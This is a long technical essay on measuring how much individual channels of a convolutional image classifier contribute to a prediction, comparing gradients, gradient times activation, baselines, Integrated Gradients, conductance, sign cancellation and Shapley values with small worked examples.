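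Batch normalisation subtracts a channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies the result by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images, so multiplying the convolution's weights by $c$ has almost no effect on the channel's activation. The channel can still be rescaled through $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which take the place of the incoming weights and bias. Multiplying both by $c$ and dividing the outgoing weights by $c$ leaves every prediction unchanged, and the gradient again shrinks by a factor of $c$. After training, the mean and standard deviation are fixed, so engineers can fold the whole operation into the convolution, as Nagel and colleagues did before rescaling.

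A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so several blocks in a row add to the same channel $k$ of a running sum. The connection passes that channel along with a fixed weight of 1, which can't be divided by $c$, so the blocks must share one factor for the channel. One can still rescale channel $k$ by multiplying everything that feeds into it by $c$, in all the blocks that share it, and dividing the weights applied to it by $c$. The channels of the running sum can therefore still change places in the ranking. Channels between two convolutions inside a block can each have their own factor, and Nagel and colleagues rescaled only those. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) notes that its results on rescaling extend to networks with pooling and skip connections.

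The choice of activation function matters more. MobileNetV2 normally uses ReLU6, which caps activations at 6, so rescaling a channel would also require changing its cap. Nagel and colleagues replaced ReLU6 with an ordinary ReLU, which lowered accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. Lo and colleagues' face-recognition network uses tanh, which doesn't have this scaling symmetry.

### A product of weights

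The gradient can also rank parts of a network in reverse order of size. Along a single path through a ReLU network, as long as every unit on the path is on, the signal is multiplied by one weight after another. If we ignore the biases and everything off the path, an input of 1 gives

$$y=\prod_i w_i,\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial w_j}=\prod_{i\neq j}w_i=\frac{y}{w_j}.$$

When the output is a product of weights, the smallest weight has the largest gradient. For example, weights of 0.5, 2 and 10 give an output of 10 and gradients of 20, 5 and 1, respectively. But setting any one of the weights to zero makes the output zero, so all three have the same ablation effect.

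Rescaling can also reverse this ranking. Multiplying the first weight by 40 and dividing the third by 40 gives weights of 20, 2 and 0.25. The output is still 10, but the gradients are now 0.5, 5 and 40.

Multiplying each gradient by its weight gives 10 for every factor, both before and after rescaling, which is exactly the effect of removing it.

### Gradient times activation

The same multiplication works for channels. To estimate what happens when a channel is set to zero, start at its actual activations and follow the gradient down to zero:

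$$y(a\text{ with }a_k=0)\approx y(a)-\sum_{i,j}a_k(i,j)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k(i,j)}.$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the output as a straight line with the slope it has at the current point. Rearranging gives an estimate of the ablation effect:

$$E_k\approx T_k=\sum_{i,j}a_k(i,j)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k(i,j)}.$$

$T_k$ is zero if the channel is off. Rescaling the channel doesn't change $T_k$, because the activation is multiplied by $c$ and the gradient is divided by $c$. $T_k$ gives the exact effect of removing the channel if the logit is linear in the channel's activations as they are reduced to zero, for example when no later ReLU switches on or off and no max-pooling step selects a different input. In the four-channel example, $T_k$ correctly scores A at 4 and B and D at zero, but it also scores C at zero, although removing C lowers the logit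 by 3.

$T_k$ is also the derivative of $y$ with respect to a gate $g_k$ that multiplies the whole feature map, evaluated at the gate's normal value of 1. Lowering the gate to 0.99 reduces every activation in the channel by 1%, so an equal step in each gate changes every channel by the same percentage.

Dhamdhere and colleagues list the activation and its product with the gradient as the usual proxies for the importance of a hidden unit. The best-known use of the product is in pruning. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, apply it to the loss $L$ instead of a logit. For a feature map with $N$ positions, their score is

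$$\Theta_k=\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}a_k(i,j)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k(i,j)}\right|.$$

They average the scores over images and scale them within each layer. Then they remove the channel with the lowest score, train the network a little more and repeat. They ignore the approximation error, mainly because it takes too long to compute and partly because ReLUs tend to keep the second-order term small. The second reason is weak, since removing a channel can switch later ReLUs on or off even if the second derivative at the starting point is zero.

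The absolute value distinguishes their criterion from Optimal Brain Damage, an older pruning method. At the end of training, the loss gradients average about zero over the training images, so Optimal Brain Damage drops the first-order term and uses second derivatives. Molchanov and colleagues reply that the term still varies from image to image. If it is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, its absolute value averages $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. A channel scores high if removing it would change the loss a lot on individual images, even if the increases and decreases cancel. This is reasonable for pruning, but explaining a single prediction requires the sign of the change.

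In a later version, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, square the derivative with respect to the gate. If the gate comes right after batch normalisation, this equals

$$\Big(\gamma_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial\gamma_k}+\beta_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta_k}\Big)^2,$$

so a program can compute the score without storing the activations separately for this purpose. *Soft Masking for Cost-Constrained Channel Pruning* (2022) proves that the expression inside the bracket also equals the sum of gradient times weight over the channel's outgoing weights.

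The gate has to come after the normalisation. In one of the 2019 experiments, the rank correlation with the effect of actual removal fell from 0.955 to 0.275 when the gate was placed before it. A likely reason is that batch normalisation cancels any small change in the gate, so the derivative over a whole batch is close to zero even for an essential channel.

### Showing people which channels contributed

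In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) use gradient times activation to explain individual predictions by GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Their interactive display shows the channels that contributed most to the output. Each channel has an icon, an image optimised to activate it strongly, so a viewer sees something like a floppy ear instead of a channel number. Pointing at a channel brings up a heatmap of where it was active and a list of the classes it supports. Clicking on it traces the contributions back to channels in earlier layers and forward to those in later layers.

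Olah and colleagues distinguish sensitivity from contribution in much the same way. They say that gradients help show what would change the network's behaviour, while attributions help show what caused its present behaviour.

They call their interfaces speculative and describe the linear approximation as a fairly simple method that other attribution methods could replace. They also acknowledge that adding up a channel's scores over positions is "extremely lossy" because it hides where the channel mattered, and that checking the many channels with small effects would take a person hours.

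Olah and colleagues' more basic worry is that attribution may be unreliable in general, partly because credit can depend on the path from the baseline. They consider attribution between adjacent layers safe because the mapping is essentially linear. For layers further apart, they report that attribution between high-level features and the output is more consistent than attribution to the input, and they don't believe that path dependence dominates. But consistent scores can still be wrong, so consistency is weaker evidence than removing the channels and measuring the effect.

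### Why zero is a choice

Multiplying by the activation solves the problem of units but creates a new one, because the score now depends on where zero is. Suppose we add a constant $d$ to channel $k$ at every position, after its ReLU, and correct the next layer's biases:

$$a'_k(i,j)=a_k(i,j)+d,\qquad b'_m=b_m-d\sum_{u,v}G_m(k,u,v).$$

The extra input and the correction cancel, so every $z_m$ stays the same. (If the next layer pads the edges of its input with zeros, the padding for this channel has to become $d$.) The outgoing weights haven't changed, so the gradient hasn't either. But the product has:

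$$T'_k=\sum_{i,j}\big(a_k(i,j)+d\big)\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k(i,j)}=T_k+d\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k(i,j)}.$$

In the two-channel example, adding 1 to channel 1 and subtracting 6 from the next bias leaves the logit at 11 but reverses the ranking by gradient times activation:

| Version of the network | Activations | Gradients | Gradient times activation | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
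| Original | 0.5, 4 | 6, 2 | 3, 8 | 11 |
| Channel 1 rescaled with $c=6$ | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 3, 8 | 11 |
| Channel 1 shifted by $d=1$ | 1.5, 4 | 6, 2 | 9, 8 | 11 |

*Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013) treats scaling and shifting a unit's activity as a single change of measurement units. For example, one can write the same network with activities between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1. A unit at the bottom of its range contributes nothing in the first version but can contribute a great deal in the second.

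Zero is a natural baseline for channels that are often off, because a ReLU outputs zero when its filter finds nothing. The case for zero is weak for channels that are almost always on. Nagel and colleagues shifted such channels in MobileNetV2 while keeping ordinary ReLUs. From each channel they subtracted a constant that they expected it to exceed 99.865% of the time, and they moved that constant into the next layer's biases. Accuracy fell only from 71.70% to 71.57%. Gradient times activation had therefore credited those channels partly for a constant that works almost as well as a bias. Researchers have used a similar shift of the input image to criticise saliency maps.

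The alternative is to state a baseline $r_k$ for each channel and measure from there:

$$T_k(r_k)=\sum_{i,j}\big(a_k(i,j)-r_k\big)\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k(i,j)}.$$

If $r_k$ is the channel's mean over a dataset, neither rescaling nor shifting affects the score, because the mean scales and shifts with the activations. But the score then depends on the dataset, and an inactive channel no longer scores zero. Suppose a channel is inactive at all four of its positions, has a gradient of 3 at each, and has a mean activation of 0.5. Its score is 0 relative to zero and $4\times(0-0.5)\times3=-6$ relative to its mean. Removing the channel would change nothing, but the logit would be an estimated 6 points higher if the channel were as active as it is on average.

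## Saturation, thresholds and noisy gradients

The baseline sets the value a channel's activation takes when the channel is removed, but gradient times activation still relies on the slope at the original activation. If the slope changes between those two values, the estimated effect of the removal can be far off, just as the slope at a hill's summit gives a poor estimate of its height.

### Two small networks

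Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tiny networks, both of which are printed with an error. In the first, a hidden unit doubles the input, $h=2x$, and the output is $y=\min(h,1)$. (The paper has $\max(h,1)$, which is flat below 1 and rises above it, so the example needs the minimum.) An input of 1 gives $h=2$ and $y=1$. A slight change in $h$ leaves the output at 1, so the gradient and gradient times activation are both zero. Yet setting $h$ to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. The output depends on the unit, but the gradient doesn't reflect this because the unit is saturated.

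The second network has $h=x$ and $y=\max(h-1,0)$, so the unit has no effect until it passes a threshold of 1. The paper uses an input of $1-\varepsilon$, just below the threshold, where the output and gradient are both zero and gradient times activation correctly gives a score of zero. The paper instead reports a gradient of 1 and a score of $1-\varepsilon$. The example needs an input just above the threshold, such as $1+\varepsilon$, where the output is $\varepsilon$, the gradient is 1 and the score is $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the score is 1.01 and the output is 0.01, so the score is 101 times too large.

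Negative biases create such thresholds throughout a convolutional network. If a channel has only just switched on a unit in the next layer, most of its activation was needed to reach the threshold, but gradient times activation counts all of it as influence.

Dhamdhere and colleagues add that the score can have the wrong sign. For instance, let $y=-h+3\max(h-1,0)$ and $h=1.2$. The unit lowers the output from 0 at $h=0$ to $-0.6$, but the gradient at 1.2 is 2, so the unit's score is $+2.4$.

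### Why people usually differentiate logits

The softmax saturates too. If $u=\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$ is the log-odds of class $c$, then for any activation $a$,

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a}=p_c(1-p_c)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial a}.$$

The factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5, but only 0.0099 when it is 0.99.

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes an image that the Inception network labeled "fireboat" with a probability of 0.999961. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient and adding up the products gave only 0.000046. When the researchers darkened the image step by step, the probability barely changed until the image was down to about a fifth of its original brightness.

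At that probability the softmax factor is about 0.000039, and dividing 0.000046 by it gives a first-order estimate of 1.2 for the log-odds. The actual log-odds is about 10.2, and it is below zero for a black image, which gets a probability near zero. So the softmax caused most of the shrinkage, but the log-odds had also levelled off.

For a single image, this factor is the same for every channel, so it doesn't change the ranking. It matters when averaging over images, because an image with a probability of 0.5 counts about 2,500 times as much as one with a probability of 0.9999 if their log-odds have equal gradients.

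Logits avoid this shrinkage, and most methods in the Grad-CAM family use them, according to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025). But logits have another weakness, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, exploited this in VGG19, an image classifier. They added ten times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer to every logit. The altered network made exactly the same predictions, but in their examples Grad-CAM's heatmaps for the logits highlighted the top left corner, whatever the image showed. Heatmaps for the probabilities stayed the same.

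Someone could use the same trick to put the channels in any order by logit gradient, without changing any probability, by adding a different multiple of each channel's activations to all the logits. Lerma and Lucas say ordinary training could conceivably produce something similar by accident, since the loss doesn't depend on the added amount, but they don't show that it happens.

One remedy is to subtract the mean over all classes, as *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) does with contributions. This removes anything that all the logits share, and the result doesn't shrink when the network is confident.

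Papers disagree on whether to take gradients of logits or of probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* recommends logits for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish, and probabilities for methods that integrate gradients along a path. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), Grad-CAM and related methods instead did better with probabilities, and integration methods with logits. Both papers concern attribution maps of the image, so neither shows which output ranks channels better.

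### Gradients that jump between similar images

The gradient of a logit can also differ sharply between two images that look alike. In a ReLU network, the derivative of the logit with respect to a hidden unit is a sum over all paths from that unit to the logit. Each path adds the product of its weights if every later unit along it is active. When a small change in the image switches one of these later units on or off, the sum gains or loses the contributions of all paths through that unit at once.

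In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) measured how the gradient varies with the input in networks with random, untrained weights. Each network took a single number as input and had 200 ReLUs per layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input was almost no help in predicting the gradient at the next.

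They explain this by counting paths through the network. Suppose that each of two inputs switches on half the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are on for both. At each layer, a path that is on for the first input then has a one-in-two chance of staying on for the second. After $L$ layers, the two inputs share $1/2^L$ of their paths. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the two gradients is also $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

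The same calculation applies to two nearly identical images, which share far more than half of their active units. If they share 95% in every layer, the correlation after $L$ layers is $0.95^L$, which is 0.60 after 10 layers and 0.08 after 50.

With residual connections, the correlation between gradients at different inputs decays much more slowly with depth. For a 100-layer residual network with batch normalisation, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1 between the gradients at typical inputs, or 0.7 if the network multiplies each block's output by 0.1. For a plain network of that depth, the correlation is practically zero. They found a similar difference between plain and residual convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

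Since $L$ counts only the layers between a unit and the output, gradients should be noisier for early channels than for late ones.

However, these results describe networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect but don't say by how much. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tested a trained Inception network on a series of images that changed in small steps from an original image to a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image correctly, but the derivatives for the pixel they tracked changed substantially.

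Their remedy, also called SmoothGrad, is to average the gradient over $n$ copies of the image with random noise added. They apply it to pixels, but it carries over to channels:

$$\hat s_k(i,j)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k(i,j)}\bigg|_{x+\eta_r},\qquad \eta_r\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

To turn this into a gradient-magnitude score, it is better to take absolute values after averaging. Taking them first makes fluctuations around zero add up instead of cancelling, which moves the noisiest channels up the ranking.

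Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps when $\sigma$ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answers to compare them with. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map may be important to the network. Clearer maps are therefore weak evidence that the averaged gradient is a better measure of influence.

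Averaging doesn't fix saturation unless the noise is strong enough to reach the region where the output changes. In the first small network, where $h=2$, the gradient stays at zero for every copy in which $h$ remains above 1. The average is also still a sensitivity, so it depends on each channel's units. The noise can also cause errors by pushing pixels outside their valid range, for example below black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that the share of noise this adds to SmoothGrad's maps can be as high as 12.62%.

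### Adding up gradients along a path

Getting past saturation requires gradients from further away, where the output is still changing. Integrated Gradients collects them, here along a straight line of images instead of activations, from a baseline image $x^0$ to the actual image $x$:

$$x(\alpha)=x^0+\alpha(x-x^0),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

For pixel $q$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_q=(x_q-x^0_q)\int_0^1\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_q}\bigg|_{x(\alpha)}d\alpha.$$

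There are several ways to carry this idea over to channels. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, average the derivative for a hidden unit over any chosen distribution of images, such as all images of a class. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the measure internal influence and compute it over the images on the straight line. Summed over a channel's positions, it is

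$$\mathrm{Infl}_k=\sum_{i,j}\int_0^1\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k(i,j)}\bigg|_{x(\alpha)}d\alpha.$$

Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues propose instead, is the part of the pixels' Integrated Gradients that passes through the channel:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_k=\sum_{i,j}\sum_q(x_q-x^0_q)\int_0^1\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k(i,j)}\,\frac{\partial a_k(i,j)}{\partial x_q}\,d\alpha.$$

As Shrikumar and colleagues show, the sum over pixels is unnecessary. Since $x_q-x^0_q$ is the rate at which pixel $q$ changes with $\alpha$, the chain rule collapses that sum into the rate at which the activation changes:

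$$\mathrm{Cond}_k=\sum_{i,j}\int_0^1\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k(i,j)}\,\frac{da_k(i,j)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

A program can therefore go through a series of images from the baseline to the actual image, multiply each gradient by the change in activation since the previous image, and add up the products. With fifty images, this takes fifty backward passes. Dhamdhere and colleagues had needed special gradient operations that scaled badly, so they limited one of their tests to 100 images.

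This form also makes it easy to prove that the conductances of a layer add up to the change in output. Suppose that the image affects the logit only through this layer. By the chain rule, adding up the integrand over all channels and positions gives the total rate of change of the logit, so

$$\sum_k\mathrm{Cond}_k=\int_0^1\sum_{k,i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k(i,j)}\,\frac{da_k(i,j)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha=\int_0^1\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha=y(x)-y(x^0).$$

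The proof still holds with ReLUs because the logit is continuous along the line and has finitely many linear pieces, so its derivative is undefined only at isolated points. It can fail for a layer inside a residual block, where part of the signal bypasses the layer through the residual connection. The layer's conductances then leave out the contribution of that part of the signal.

Conductance also does not depend on a channel's units or zero point. Multiplying a channel by $c$ multiplies $da_k/d\alpha$ by $c$ and divides the gradient by $c$, so the two changes cancel. Adding a constant to the channel changes neither factor. Internal influence does not include $da_k/d\alpha$, so multiplying the channel by $c$ divides its internal influence by $c$.

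Here are the scores for the two small networks, with a baseline of zero, and for a third case from Dhamdhere and colleagues in which the unit's value is negative:

| Unit and output | Gradient | Gradient times activation | Internal influence | Conductance | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h=2,\ y=\min(h,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $h=1.01,\ y=\max(h-1,0)$ | 1 | 1.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
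| $h=-1,\ y=h$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, the unit lowers the output by 1 but its internal influence is $+1$, which is the wrong sign for a contribution. A channel can't be negative after a ReLU, but the same mismatch occurs when a channel is less active for the image than for the baseline. If its activation falls from 2 to 0.5 and the slope is 1 throughout, it lowers the logit by 1.5, while its internal influence is $+1$. The table is an easy test for conductance, though, because the conductance of a layer's only unit has to equal the whole change in the output.

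Leino and colleagues reject the criticism. They say their measure describes sensitivity, and they see no reason why sensitivities should add up to the output. One of their axioms requires that, in a linear model, the influence of an input equals its coefficient. By that standard, $+1$ is correct in the last row, because raising $h$ would raise the output. They suspect that both kinds of measure have their uses. This is reasonable, but only conductance measures how much of a logit came through a channel.

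It is also possible to skip the images and move the activations themselves in a straight line, as in the formula for contribution at the start. Applied to the four-channel example, this recovers the contribution of the saturated channel C. Its four activations are all 1, and its term in the logit is $3\min(\sum_i C_i,1)$. When all activations have reached a fraction $\alpha$ of their values, the sum is $4\alpha$. The gradient at each position is therefore 3 until $\alpha=\frac14$ and 0 from then on, which gives

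$$C_{\text{C}}=4\times1\times\int_0^{1/4}3\,d\alpha=3.$$

The other channels get 4 for A and 0 for B and D, so the four contributions add up to the logit of 7.

A program that approximates the integral may miss part of it. With gradients at $\alpha=0.1, 0.2,\dots,1$, only the first two fall in the rising part, and C gets 2.4 instead of 3. With 50 evenly spaced steps, C gets 2.88. Comparing the total with the actual change in the logit reveals such errors.

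### Choosing the baseline and the path

Two paths with the same endpoints can rank the same channels differently. In the earlier three-channel example, channels 1 and 2 had activations of 4 and 2 and together supplied $\max(0,a_1+a_2-3)=3$. Raising them together splits this total into contributions of 2 and 1. If channel 2 rises first, it doesn't reach the threshold, so it gets 0 and channel 1 gets all 3. If channel 1 rises first, it gets 1 and channel 2 gets the remaining 2.

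A straight path in activation space may pass through combinations of activations that no image would produce. Conductance avoids this because its activations always come from an image, but the images may be strange. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that a straight path from a zero baseline begins among inputs unlike the training data, where training did not constrain the gradients. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises the same concern about models of physical systems, where the path can cross states that make no physical sense even if both ends are realistic.

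*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys the many other paths that researchers have proposed. Some gradually sharpen a blurred image, some start with the pixels that have the smallest gradients, and some use a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic. The proof that conductances add up works for any smooth path of images, so researchers can use all these paths for channels too.

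The baseline matters at least as much. A black image doesn't usually set the channels to zero, because biases can keep some of them active. Conductance from a black image therefore differs from a contribution relative to zero activation. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* treats an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes the question clear, but warns that an average state may never occur.

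*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, a method that averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. The contributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the baselines. According to *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026), integrating along one fixed path can accumulate noise, so averaging may also reduce it.

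Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, argue that every fixed baseline adds its own bias. With a black baseline, dark pixels get low scores even when they belong to the object, because they differ little from the baseline. Choi and colleagues therefore compute a new baseline for each image. To get it, they take one step that makes the network's weights worse for that image, then adjust the image slightly until the original network responds to it much as the damaged network responds to the unaltered image.

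The network's confidence rose much more steadily along the path from this baseline to the image. For ResNet-18, the rank correlation between progress along the path and confidence was 0.97, compared with 0.69 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. But a steady rise doesn't make the scores accurate. When Choi and colleagues altered random sets of pixels (they didn't test channels), the average absolute correlation between their method's scores and the change in output was between 0.06 and 0.18, depending on the network.

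They also deliberately keep the baseline close to the image, whereas The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog recommends one far enough away to lie outside the flat region. A nearby baseline makes the path more reliable, but the scores then account only for the difference between two similar images.

Methods also differ in how they divide the change in output at each step among the channels. Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to each channel's gradient times the change in its activation. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Important Direction Gradient Integration, which uses the squared gradients instead. The contributions still add up to the total change, but for channels they again depend on the units of the activations. In the two-channel example with activations 0.5 and 4, gradients 6 and 2 and a logit of 11, Integrated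 Gradients from zero gives 3 and 8. Squared gradients divide the logit in the ratio 36 to 4, which gives 9.9 and 1.1. After the rescaling that changed the gradients to 1 and 2, squared gradients give 2.2 and 8.8, although the network computes the same function.

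## Cancellation within channels and redundancy between them

Integrating gradients along a path corrects for saturation, but it still gives one number per channel. That number is a sum of contributions from hundreds or thousands of positions, often over many images, so opposing effects can cancel out. It also can't show how the effect of removing the channel depends on which other channels are present.

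### Positions that cancel

Channel D in the four-channel example has a signed sum of 0, because positions 1 and 3 raise the logit by 2 each and the other two lower it by 2 each. But the individual positions still affect the logit. Erasing only positions 1 and 3 would lower the logit by 4, and the channel would contribute 4 on an image that activates only those two positions.

The sum of absolute values is 8, which shows that the channel has effects but not that they cancel. Noise also inflates the absolute sum. Suppose a channel has no real effect at any of its $N$ positions, and each measured value is an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The magnitude of the signed sum is typically about $\sigma\sqrt N$, because the errors partly cancel, but the absolute sum averages $N\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. For a 56 × 56 map, these are $56\sigma$ and about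 $2{,}500\sigma$.

If a second channel has the same noise and a real effect of $0.5\sigma$ at every position, its signed sum is about $1{,}570\sigma$, 28 times the typical size of the first channel's signed sum. Its absolute sum is about $2{,}810\sigma$, only 12% more than for pure noise. In a real network, errors at neighbouring positions are probably not independent, so the signed sum would separate the two channels less cleanly.

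A simple remedy is to keep two totals. If $c_k(i,j)$ is the contribution of channel $k$ at one position, they are

$$C_k^+=\sum_{i,j}\max\big(c_k(i,j),0\big),\qquad C_k^-=\sum_{i,j}\min\big(c_k(i,j),0\big).$$

D then gets 4 and −4. Adding the two totals gives the signed sum, and subtracting the second from the first gives the absolute sum. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) uses a similar split in one version of DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference input back through the network. Separating positive and negative contributions lets this version find dependencies that other methods miss.

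### Images that cancel

Contributions can cancel across images too, so the ranking depends on when the program takes the magnitude. Here are three channels with two positions each, on two images:

| Channel | Image 1 | Image 2 | Magnitude at each position | Magnitude for each image | Magnitude after averaging images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4, −4 | 4, −4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 3, 3 | −3, −3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
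| W | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each channel ranks first in one of the three columns. Molchanov and colleagues' pruning score takes the magnitude for each image, so it would rank V first and give U zero. Averaging first would suit someone looking for channels that consistently support a class, but it would miss V, which strongly affects both images.

For pruning, ignoring the sign can work better even when the effects are measured exactly. Molchanov and colleagues measured how the loss changed when they removed each of the 4,224 feature maps in VGG-16, an image classifier they had fine-tuned to recognise bird species. They then removed the maps cumulatively, without retraining, in two orders. One followed the signed change, starting with the maps whose removal lowered the loss most. The other followed the absolute change, starting with the smallest. Accuracy on the training images stayed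 higher with the second order. Evidently, removals that reduced the loss individually didn't keep doing so in combination. The experiment doesn't show whether to take the magnitude before or after combining the images, because both orders used the change in loss over the whole dataset.

### Positive and negative contributions in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues separated positive from negative contributions in a trained ResNet-50. They used the contributions described earlier, which they had computed over the ImageNet validation images with ten steps of Integrated Gradients, and split them by sign at each position before summing over positions.

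In early layers, the sizes of a channel's positive and negative contributions were highly correlated, and the correlation weakened with depth. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels detect edges and textures, which are strongly correlated across space, and that contributing in both directions may remove those correlations, as some circuits in the retina do. The correlation doesn't show how much of the total cancels, since positive contributions could always be ten times as large as negative ones and still be perfectly correlated with them. But it suggests that a net score is especially risky in early layers.

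The paper's main text splits the signs before adding up positions, but a formula in its supplement adds up the positions first. That order would give D zero on both sides.

The contributions also became more concentrated with depth. Melander and colleagues measured this with the Hoyer index, which for $n$ channels with contributions $C_k$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt n-\sum_k|C_k|\Big/\sqrt{\sum_k C_k^2}}{\sqrt n-1}.$$

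It is 0 if all contributions have the same size and 1 if a single channel makes the whole contribution.

To find channels that contribute together, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few recurring patterns. For each image, it approximates the list $C$ of channel contributions as

$$C\approx\sum_i z_i m_i.$$

Each pattern $m_i$, called a mode, assigns a non-negative weight to every channel. The loading $z_i$ measures how strongly the mode is present for a given image, and the autoencoder sets loadings below a threshold to zero. With three times as many modes as channels, the autoencoder accounted for about 85% of the variation in the contributions, averaged over layers.

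The autoencoder never received class labels, but the loadings of many modes correlated with particular classes. These correlations were stronger than those of individual channels and, particularly in the middle layers, stronger than those of modes built from activations. Melander and colleagues decomposed only the positive contributions, so the modes don't show how channels lower the logit.

The removal tests behind the earlier "black widow" result covered all 1,000 classes. For each class, Melander and colleagues took the mode most correlated with it and either removed the channels with the largest weights or kept only those channels. They had to remove fewer channels to wipe out recognition of the target class when the modes were built from contributions than when they were built from activations. Removal became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network.

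The method also worked for dogs, a category that isn't one of the 1,000 classes. The test combined all the modes whose correlation with dog images exceeded 0.2. Removing the combined mode's channels in layers 12 to 15 eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only those channels preserved that ability and reduced accuracy on everything else to near zero.

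These tests are good evidence that contributions identify groups of channels a class depends on. However, they compare contributions with activations, so they don't show whether a plain gradient would have found the same groups. Integrated Gradients took 4.1 hours on one graphics processor for the whole dataset, compared with 1.3 hours for activation times a normalised gradient.

A mode also shows only that channels contribute on the same images. Their effects might add up, each channel might be useless without the others, or any one of them might be enough.

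### When either channel is enough

Suppose two channels, E and F, have one position each and together add $5\min(E+F,1)$ to the logit. Both activations are 1, so their sum is 2, which is past the limit of 1, and both gradients are zero. Removing either channel leaves the logit unchanged, because the other still reaches the limit alone. But removing both lowers the logit by 5.

Single ablation showed the effect of the saturated channel C, which the gradient did not. But it also fails for E and F, which get the same scores as two channels with no connection to the output.

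A better formula for the scores can't fix this. E and F must both score 0 to predict the effect of removing either one alone, but their scores must add up to 5 to predict the effect of removing both. For $n$ channels there are $2^n-1$ sets to remove, and $n$ scores can predict all those effects by addition only if the channels don't interact.

Rescoring after each removal helps because the ablation effect of E rises from 0 to 5 once F is removed. A program that scores every channel once and removes the two with the lowest scores would lose the 5 points. Molchanov and colleagues rescore after each removal for this reason, although the derivation of their score assumes that channels are independent.

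Removing some units can also switch on others that were inactive. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, demonstrate this with a pruning algorithm designed to produce the effect. It repeatedly removes the unit with the smallest non-zero product of gradient and activation, so it never removes a unit that is off. When they ran it on VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet images until 10% of the units were left, about 69% of the remaining units had been off in the intact network. An existing method that learns a gate for each unit did much better when its gates started fully open, but about 8% of the units it kept had also been off. A score of zero for an inactive unit is therefore reliable only while the earlier layers stay unchanged.

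### Dividing the credit

Shapley values, which come from game theory, take joint removals into account. Let $V(S)$ be the output when only the channels in the set $S$ are intact. Starting with none of the channels, restore them one at a time and credit each with the change in output when it returns. A channel's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\not\ni k}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big(V(S\cup\{k\})-V(S)\Big).$$

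If E returns before F, E gets 5 and F gets 0. If F returns first, the credits reverse, so each has a Shapley value of 2.5. Shapley values add up to the difference between the intact network and one without any of the channels.

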